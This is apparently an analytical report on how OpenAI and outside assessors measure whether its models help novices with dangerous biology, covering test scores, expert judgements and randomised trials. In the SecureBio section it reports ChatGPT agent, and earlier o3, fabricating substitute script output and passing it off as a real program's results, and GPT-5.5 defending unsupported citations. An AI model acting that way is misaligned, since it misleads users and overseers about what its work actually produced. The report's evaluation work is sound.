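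gpt-5-thinking had the highest score of any model on this test, one percentage point above o3. With 156 questions, one point is fewer than two questions. If the questions are a sample of all those the scientists might have written, any score between 30% and 50% has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. The true margin is probably wider, since the questions come in threes about the same procedure. The confidence intervals in OpenAI's charts do not capture this kind of uncertainty. They mainly reflect how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same questions repeatedly, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow for small tests. The result gives almost no reason to think that gpt-5-thinking is better than o3 at troubleshooting.

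The human baseline is also uncertain. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so replacing those two experts with others could have moved the threshold by several points.

### Scores in 2026

OpenAI has kept four of the tests and now publishes some exact scores. The table gives the best result from the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna), released in July 2026, and two results for GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

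| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | Astra, as scored | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

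Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. The true figure should lie between the two scores. Both scores are above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and both are below it on ProtocolQA, so the refusals don't affect whether Astra passes the threshold on these three tests.

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Its two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, which implies 16 refusals. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly. It probably would have done so, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the rest. Blind guessing would have added only four correct answers. OpenAI could narrow the gap between the two scores by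 running a helpful-only version on these questions, as it did for several tests of Critical capability in the same card.

Most of the expert baselines have now fallen:

- On the virology questions, every model that OpenAI reports on in its GPT-5.6 card exceeds even the stricter threshold of 31%. Sol's 55.5% is two and a half times the average virologist's score.
- On the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the experts' consensus only if refusals counted as correct. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computing power, then scored 81.67%, apparently without that allowance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That is 49 questions, one more than the threshold.
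- On TroubleshootingBench, Sol and Astra are both well above the 80th-percentile expert.
- On ProtocolQA, no model in these cards has reached 54%. But Sol's 43.5% is above the 42% that the median scientist scored in 2025, a comparison that OpenAI does not make in its discussion of the GPT-5.6 results.

The thresholds are not equally strict. OpenAI now describes the threshold on three of the tests as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but on the tacit-knowledge test it uses the consensus of all the experts, which is 17 points higher than the 80th percentile. If OpenAI applied the 80th percentile there too, every model in the 2025 comparisons would have passed, and so would Astra, even with all its refusals marked wrong.

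OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, and it is considering retiring both. In July, it attributed the GPT-5.6 models' lower scores than GPT-5.5 on both tests to saturation and noise. Terra scored highest of the three GPT-5.6 models on the tacit-knowledge test, even though it is cheaper and less capable than Sol, which also suggests that the differences in score mean little.

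Scores on TroubleshootingBench seem to have stalled at about 48%, which is harder to explain than a plateau near 90%. The questions models still get wrong might be faulty or ambiguous, or might leave out information needed to answer them. In that case, 48% may be close to the highest score anyone could reasonably get. Alternatively, the questions may be sound and the models may have stopped improving at the practical judgement they require, which would be an important finding about the models' limits. OpenAI could investigate by having experts review the questions every model gets wrong.

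If both tests are excluded, models comfortably pass one of the remaining two, the virology test, and fail the other, ProtocolQA. Their failure on ProtocolQA is surprising because its procedures are published and its errors are meant to be obvious. Marking may partly explain the difference, since the virology questions list the possible answers, while on ProtocolQA a model has to give an answer that matches what the marker expects.

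Comparing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 gives a rough check on whether training in biology raises scores on these tests. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 on additional life-science material, and released it only to approved organisations. OpenAI reports that it equals or beats GPT-5.5 on every biology test in its card except the virology questions, and attributes the exception to not having trained the model specifically on virology. On Labwork Bench, a separate test of how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the outcome, it scored 63.2% against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI presents Labwork Bench as a measure of benefit to scientists and TroubleshootingBench as a measure of danger, though both test the same sort of skill.

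OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, on general biochemistry tasks such as predicting the products of reactions. It decided in advance that a 30% improvement would call for further investigation. The score rose from 30.97% to 32.32%. Because the test compares each model only with the last, small gains could add up over several models without triggering an investigation, a problem the framework's fixed 2021 baseline avoids. The test is not among the biology tests for GPT-5.6.

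### From expert answers to a successful novice

A virologist who scores 22% on VCT can still grow a virus, so competence at the bench evidently does not require the ability to answer most of these questions. A model that scores 55% cannot grow a virus, and neither can most people who read its answers. The tests measure something that helps with laboratory work, but it is only loosely connected with doing that work successfully.

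In each test question, a specialist has described the failed experiment and chosen which details to include. Novices have to do this themselves. They might tell the model that nothing grew but leave out the step they got wrong, because they don't know it was wrong. So even a model that would answer the specialist's question very well may never be asked it. Many of the virology questions include images, which could also help novices if they know what to photograph.

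A novice must also cope with bad advice. Excluding the questions it refused, Astra got roughly four in ten wrong on TroubleshootingBench. A novice may have to spend a week trying a poor suggestion to discover a flaw that an expert might recognise before acting on it.

How much this matters depends on whether the novice can recover from mistakes. A harmless laboratory project might run into ten problems, each of which will end it unless it is solved. If the model's advice solves each problem half the time and the novice gets only one attempt at each, he will finish about once in a thousand tries. If he gets three attempts at each problem, and each new suggestion also has a 50% chance of working, he will finish about 26% of the time. The model's test score would be the same in both cases, even though it is nearly useless in the first and a great help in the second. In practice, 26% is too optimistic,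 because a model that gives wrong advice on a problem will often do so again. The written tests provide little evidence about how models and novices recover from failure together.

It is still reasonable to take the scores seriously, because students learn laboratory work largely by asking someone experienced what went wrong. A novice with a patient specialist on call would surely do better than one with a textbook. A model that answers as well as the specialist could provide much of that help at any hour, but it could not watch the novice work. The disagreement over the tests is largely about how much of a good teacher's value comes from answering questions rather than watching the student.

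Expert baselines are also a problem because uplift does not depend on whether the model matches an expert. Suppose that novices would answer 10% of the ProtocolQA questions correctly with the tools of 2021, and 40% with a model. The model would have quadrupled their score, but 40% is still below the median scientist's score and well below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI has reported no novice scores on any of these tests, with or without a model. Collecting them would be much cheaper than a laboratory study, and would at least show whether people with basic training can get good answers from the model and recognise them.

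These weaknesses affect low scores as well as high ones. Righetti argued that good results on a test could not support OpenAI's claim that o1-preview was safe in novices' hands. Harder tests with expert baselines make it easier to judge how much a model knows, but neither passing nor failing them shows whether the model would help a novice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in its 2025 review of biorisk evaluations that models were quickly saturating the published question sets, and that those sets leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Written tests can do little about the second problem. TroubleshootingBench addressed the first, whether or not that was its purpose, but within about a year OpenAI was considering retiring it.

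OpenAI reported that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds, but wrote that studies of people working in laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion".

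## Judgements by biologists and outside assessors

Studies of people working in laboratories are slow and expensive. A quicker way to go beyond written tests is to let biologists use a model for a few hours and ask them how much it would help somebody else. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, and has also had SecureBio assess that model and several later ones.

### Seven experts on ChatGPT agent

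The seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They asked the agent questions, such as how to troubleshoot a procedure, and gave it tasks to carry out, such as operating biological design software. Their survey also included a comparison of the agent with other models and resources they knew.

The experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, averaged over the tasks they attempted. This can't be read as a 77% success rate, because the scale starts at 1 and OpenAI does not explain what its points meant. The average also combines answering questions, which the agent did roughly as well as a subject-matter expert, with taking actions, which it did less well, perhaps because of technical glitches and incomplete responses. OpenAI had asked the experts for comparisons but published no matching score for o3 or a search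 engine, so the rating indicates how good the agent is but not how much it adds beyond those tools.

The experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes and significantly uplift its users, especially graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already have laboratory experience and judgement. An inexperienced user, such as OpenAI's example of an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Some of the agent's details were wrong, and these errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts concluded that "the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist".

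This finding could support either decision about the High threshold. The undergraduate is almost exactly the novice the threshold describes, and the experts believed that this person would still lack the skills and judgement the work requires, even with the agent. The people they expected to gain most have more than a basic background. On that reading, the survey counts against a High designation. But the framework refers to "anyone" with a basic background, and the experts singled out one such person, the resourceful novice who keeps going. An error that sets the work back by months would probably end the attempt of someone with little money or patience, though a determined attacker might start again.

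The framework also doesn't specify whether researchers from other disciplines count as novices. An experienced plant biologist, for example, may have only a basic background in virology but far better practical skills than a student. If such researchers do count as novices, the experts' strongest finding applies directly to the High threshold.

The time the agent saves also has to be weighed against the time lost to its errors. Suppose it saves a novice three days of reading on each of 40 questions, or about four months in total. One serious error that sets the novice back three months leaves them a month ahead, and a second leaves them two months behind. The experts expected both savings and losses, but they could not observe how many of each a real project would involve, or what mistakes the same novice would have made with the tools of 2021.

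### Comparing ChatGPT agent with o3

SecureBio tested whether ChatGPT agent could do things that o3 could not. Eight members of its AI team used the helpful-only version through the ChatGPT platform, entering small sets of questions from SecureBio's tests by hand. Some were hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and the rest were control questions that o3 always answered correctly. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly, so none was impossible.

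The agent showed no gain over o3 when SecureBio gave it 25 questions from the VCT, the virology test that OpenAI also uses. Both models answered the ten control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones. A test this small can't rule out a modest improvement, because a model with a 15% chance of solving each hard question would still fail all 15 about one time in eleven.

SecureBio also chose ten questions from each of two other tests, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on molecular biology. Around the time of this testing, the agent appeared to switch to short, single-step answers. It scored below o3, but the assessors could no longer tell whether the score reflected the model's ability or a fault in the product.

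The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually failed and that required a thorough literature search, for example to find the answer in a single publication or assemble it from several. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This result is suggestive, because an agent no better than o3 would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. With one fewer correct answer it would have been unremarkable, since such an agent would get three or more right about 18% of the time.

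The choice of questions also favoured the agent, because SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually missed. Equally capable models can miss different questions, so any model of similar ability might have outscored o3 on this set.

Even so, the result is plausible, because OpenAI built ChatGPT agent to search many sources. SecureBio chose questions that a model could answer only by looking things up, whereas OpenAI tried to exclude looked-up answers from its own test of faulty published procedures. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly as good as o3 on tasks that gain little from combining sources and better on those that gain a lot. It considered some of the resulting capabilities new in kind and particularly useful to a malicious actor.

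SecureBio also tested the agent on computer-based tasks. It completed a DNA design task almost perfectly and partly succeeded at one about obtaining a pathogen, where it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It failed a task that required a protein-design program. It could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. The assessors recognised the false results, but a novice might have built the next stage of a project on them.

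Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. They also found it better at handling a request with many parts, from background knowledge to practical help, in a single exchange. A test of separate short questions would not measure this second improvement.

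### Signature Science and novel threats

OpenAI also engaged experts from Signature Science, which specialises in national security work in the life sciences. They designed scenarios in which ChatGPT agent, without its safeguards, might help someone create a novel threat, then judged the results against OpenAI's risk thresholds and rated none as Critical. The model could summarise published work on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

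This exercise is evidence about the Critical threshold because version 2 of the framework includes novel threats only at that level. A model could fail every scenario and still meet the High threshold. Under the 2023 beta, the exercise would also have been evidence about the High threshold.

The result is mildly reassuring about Critical capability, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI had reported how many experts took part, how many scenarios they designed and how long they spent. The experts' positive finding may be more relevant to High than their negative one, because a model that is good at summarising the literature on new threats is probably also good at doing so for known ones.

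### Comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3

OpenAI's biology assessment of gpt-5-thinking, published three weeks later, included neither an expert survey nor an exercise like Signature Science's. Its only outside assessment was SecureBio's. This time SecureBio used the API, which lets software query a model directly, and ran each test ten times. It no longer had to rely on a handful of chosen questions. The table gives OpenAI's published average scores.

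| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | Not reported | 22.6% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% | Not reported |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
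| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% | Not reported |

The models did far better than the human experts on every test with a human score, even though each expert answered questions tailored to their own specialism. Other companies' models did too. xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.7% on the molecular biology test, higher than any OpenAI model.

The differences between gpt-5-thinking and o3 are small. On the four tests that have scores for both helpful-only versions, gpt-5-thinking scored higher on two and lower on two, and its average was less than one percentage point higher.

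SecureBio found much the same on longer tasks. On a DNA construct design task, the helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored 82.5% and 83.0%. On a task of writing code for a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 15%, while o3 and the human experts each scored 22%. OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking "substantially outperformed experienced human baseliners" on these tasks, but it scored below the human experts on the robot task.

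SecureBio's staff also questioned the helpful-only version by hand and found it broadly similar to o3 in capability. OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High, so this finding gives no reason to place gpt-5-thinking in a higher class than o3. The finding is equally consistent with o3 already having been High. Comparing two recent models can't settle that, because the framework measures uplift against the tools of 2021.

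### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio published its own reports on two of OpenAI's 2026 models. Both scored considerably higher on SecureBio's knowledge tests than gpt-5-thinking had. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are the highest that OpenAI reports for any version SecureBio tested.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
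| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68.3% |

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The later version outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two World-Class Biology questions, both in their own field. No earlier OpenAI model had beaten every expert on the VCT. This result is stronger than beating the average expert, but it is not fully independent of OpenAI's own evidence because OpenAI also uses the VCT.

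SecureBio called its results on practical computer tasks "less conclusive". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, but GPT-5.5 still refused many of them. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks covering the stages of a protein-design project, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. Refusals also made scoring difficult. In one task, the model refused on every attempt but still earned points because it then offered an alternative that met many of the original requirements. Assessors who count refusals as failures underestimate what the model can do, but if they discard those attempts, they may have almost none left.

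GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on ABC-Bench, a set of three other computer tasks, but set no records. SecureBio found that the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple programming mistakes.

Three SecureBio biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. The models discussed concepts but usually withheld practical detail. The biologists thought this would probably limit how much the models helped novices, but that experienced people might still use them to find a project's bottlenecks and choose a direction.

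That judgement mostly concerns the models' safeguards rather than the High threshold. The models withheld practical detail because OpenAI had trained them to do so, whereas the threshold depends on what a model could do without that training. Refusals also prevented two of the three biologists from finding the limits of the models' knowledge in their own fields.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined whether a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios. OpenAI reports that CAISI found no broad increase in capability over the helpful-only GPT-5. By contrast, scores on SecureBio's tests had risen by six to eleven points since gpt-5-thinking. Experts may have gained little from the additional knowledge because they already had much of it, or CAISI's scenarios may have depended on abilities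 that SecureBio's tests don't measure. OpenAI gives too little detail about the scenarios to decide between these explanations.

SecureBio had access to both the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI intended to release and a helpful-only version. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests and every earlier model on three. It improved most on World-Class Biology, where it scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5.

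That comparison uses a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also cites, but SecureBio's April report gives 53.2%. The scores may differ because SecureBio also tested the released version of GPT-5.5, as it had planned, or because it ran the model with different software. The 6.5-point gap is wider than all but one of the gaps between gpt-5-thinking and o3 in the 2025 assessment, so small differences between models deserve little weight unless SecureBio tested the models in the same way.

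GPT-5.6 Sol improved less on practical computer work. In a test that involves rebuilding a published biological AI tool using only the scientific paper that describes it, the helpful-only version of Sol scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. It also set a record on a task concerning the security checks used by DNA suppliers, but SecureBio judged that its solution would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice.

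After working with the model, SecureBio's biologists concluded that it gave "meaningful expert uplift", although it still needed a person's judgement. In its account of the assessment, OpenAI mentions laboratory experts with little computing experience as likely to benefit. Neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's account includes a finding about novices.

### Access and independence

Outside assessors depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. OpenAI can limit how long they have it and which safeguards are switched off, and both limits affected what SecureBio could learn about GPT-5.5. SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It requests versions without safety training, chooses its own methods and discloses which versions it received. It asks some companies to cover its costs but does not accept payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports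 before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had less freedom when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR considers some confidentiality valuable because it lets developers share technical details they would not make public. But readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed the conclusions.

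SecureBio also has continuing business with the companies whose models it assesses. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, reports that SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers and has supplied material to help them make their models safer. These ties could discourage criticism, though SecureBio does publish unfavourable results. For example, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best models refused more than 90%.

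Assessors' own reports are valuable because a developer's summary can differ from them. OpenAI wrote that the versions of GPT-5.5 SecureBio tested had stronger guardrails against giving out dangerous knowledge than its previous leading model. In its published report, SecureBio described the models' behaviour as consistent with GPT-5.4 and noted that differences in the safeguards made direct comparison difficult. OpenAI passed on SecureBio's concern that the models could help experts with sophisticated planning, but left out SecureBio's judgement that the models' caution would probably limit how much they helped novices. The findings above on ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking come from OpenAI's summaries, so they may omit similar details.

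### What experienced people notice

Experts can judge answers that no test author anticipated. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a follow-up study not yet published. It then correctly interpreted two figures from that study. Only someone who knew the unpublished work could have recognised how good these answers were.

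Experts can also recognise plausible mistakes. GPT-5.5 sometimes cited papers that did not support its claims, and it defended those claims until someone pointed out the error. An expert who knows the paper can correct the model and continue, but a novice may never learn that anything is wrong. So an expert's success with a model is a poor guide to a novice's, because the expert contributes some of the judgement that the novice lacks.

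The experts had to estimate novice uplift by imagining how someone less skilled would use the model, and they could easily err in either direction. An expert who reads an incomplete answer may fill in the missing steps without noticing and overestimate how useful the answer would be to a beginner. Experts may also forget how much they once needed explained, and undervalue a model that keeps answering basic questions. If most experts share a bias, asking more of them would not remove it.

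The choice of experts may matter too. All seven people in OpenAI's survey had backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity, where professionals are expected to take unlikely dangers seriously. People who teach practical classes to undergraduates might be better at judging what beginners can manage. A five-hour session is also too short to show an error delaying a project by months, so the experts' warning about such delays was a prediction based on their own experience.

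SecureBio's knowledge tests avoid some of these problems because they have fixed questions and answers, but they can't show what a novice would achieve either. Mueller and Donoughe write that it "remains an open question" how test performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

OpenAI could have made its survey easier to check by asking for a specific prediction. For example, each expert could have estimated how many undergraduates out of 100 would complete a harmless laboratory project with and without ChatGPT agent. A trial with undergraduates could then have tested those estimates.

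## Controlled trials with people

The experts who tried ChatGPT agent had to imagine how far a beginner would get with it. A randomised trial can measure this directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task, and compare how many in each group succeed. If people chose for themselves, those who used the model might also be more persistent or better at chemistry. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so the gap between the groups is an estimate of uplift. Researchers can also calculate how large a gap chance alone might produce.

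OpenAI's reported biology tests for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking did not include a trial comparing people working with the model to people working without it. OpenAI listed seven other kinds of biology evidence for ChatGPT agent, and described written tests and SecureBio's assessment for gpt-5-thinking. It had, however, run a randomised trial on an older model 18 months before it launched ChatGPT agent.

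### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The first version of the Preparedness Framework gave roughly this background as its example of basic training. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4.

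OpenAI asked the 100 participants to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage it identified in creating a biological threat, and 98 finished in the time allowed. An expert from Gryphon Scientific marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer included, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not save either group time.

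OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, although it noted that a test of total accuracy alone would have been significant. Each group also had only 25 people, which gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, that would be a gain of about 1.4 points, far more than OpenAI observed.

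Nobody had decided how large a gain would be dangerous, and a larger trial would not have solved that problem. OpenAI tried treating a score of eight out of ten as a sign of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to set a threshold. More than a year later, version 2 of the framework still had no figure for "meaningful" assistance.

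The biologists appear to have gained over three times as much accuracy as the students, who had the public version of GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, so the comparison is unfair. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and some students spent time trying to get around the refusals. The students' 0.25-point gain therefore probably understates how much GPT-4 could have helped them without its safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

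OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological terrorism remained rare. It inferred that the main obstacles were more likely a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise. A trial in which people only write answers can't show whether a model helps them overcome those obstacles.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did the practical work themselves. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's interpretation of its tests on o1-preview, was one of the paper's senior authors. OpenAI announced its decisions on ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking while the trial was running, so the results could not have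 informed either.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and other subjects. Many therefore fit the framework's description of a novice, but some had less relevant training than it requires.

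The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, OpenAI's models included o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, which left participants about two weeks to use it. ChatGPT agent is not on the list of models. The companies' separate safety filters were switched off. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models before they were assigned to a group, so the model group did not start with an advantage in general computer skills.

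The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials chosen to be safe. Participants began with accurate pipetting. The next three tasks, called the "core sequence", were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

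To keep the comparison fair, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. They blocked email and messaging for everyone, and AI tools for the internet group. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI at least once, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

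### Four people against five

The main outcome was completion of the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The table gives the number of people who succeeded at each task. For most tasks, these numbers can be calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

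| Task | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with the models and 40 of 64 without them, a gap that would occur by chance only 2.5% of the time. That result would count as significant on its own, but not after a standard correction for testing four tasks, which requires a figure below 1.25%.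 Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

The trial had too few successes to show much about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with the models. With about 75 people in each group, it would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with the models. The actual rates were far lower in both groups, even though the researchers had cut the yield required to pass virus production to a fifth of the original figure. They made that change after the trial but before they knew who had used the models.

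When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a trial has difficulty detecting whether help made a difference, which statisticians call a floor effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If the odds had tripled, the chance would have been 73%. The trial could easily have missed an effect that a safety team would consider important.

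Uplift is hard to detect in these trials mostly because the tasks are difficult. Suppose a model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4. If 40% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If only 6.6% succeed without it, the trial needs about 1,300 in each group. An eight-week laboratory study with 2,600 people would be extremely expensive, so an easier task may provide better evidence even if it resembles weapon-making less closely.

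### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62.

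If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 15 would succeed with AI models at the low end of the range (a factor of 0.74), 28 at the central estimate, and 52 at the high end. The data are therefore compatible with AI models reducing the number of novices who succeed, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. The estimated probability that they help at all is 85.5%.

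Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew few people had completed the tasks. Researchers who choose an analysis late can favour one that gives a more interesting answer, even without meaning to. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by trying other versions of the model, which gave broadly similar combined estimates. The result is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but weaker evidence than a registered outcome would have provided.

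The estimate is also for a single task, and making a weapon requires success at a series of them. If a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the number of people who completed all three. But the estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial provides no sign that the gains multiply this way.

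Even if the figure of 1.42 were exact, it would not settle whether the models met the High threshold. If ten out of 100 novices would succeed without a model, about 14 would succeed with one, and assessors would still have to decide whether four more successes were a meaningful gain.

### Progress without completion

Counting only completed tasks treats someone who fails at the last step like someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For every step except the last one in DNA assembly, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed it. The estimated probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

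These figures make a real benefit more likely, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who gives up early is absent from every later step of that task, so one early difference between the groups can be counted several times. The four probabilities are a better summary, though none is overwhelming.

The evidence of uplift is clearer for speed. In the cell culture task, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and made a median of three attempts, compared with four in the internet group. Hong and colleagues found no significant time saving on the other main tasks. The median participant in the model group passed the pipetting task after five attempts, compared with eight in the internet group.

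In the DNA assembly task, people with AI models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they took about as long to submit a correct one. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who made such a mistake lost time but no money, because the laboratory supplied everything. An attacker who had to buy the materials would also lose money and might attract attention by ordering more.

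The people who used AI models most did not do clearly better at cell culture. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test predicted success better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success, close to the 1.8 times associated with being in the model group. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models helped people with higher reasoning scores more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture, and a trial of this size could miss a moderate difference.

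### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

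This improvement is about three and a half times as many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Starting from 5% correct, their 95% interval corresponds to roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as many correct answers. That barely overlaps with the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a laboratory task, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

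Four of the problem sets also had scores from human experts who worked without AI. The three sets below come from SecureBio, which also uses them to test models.

| SecureBio test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

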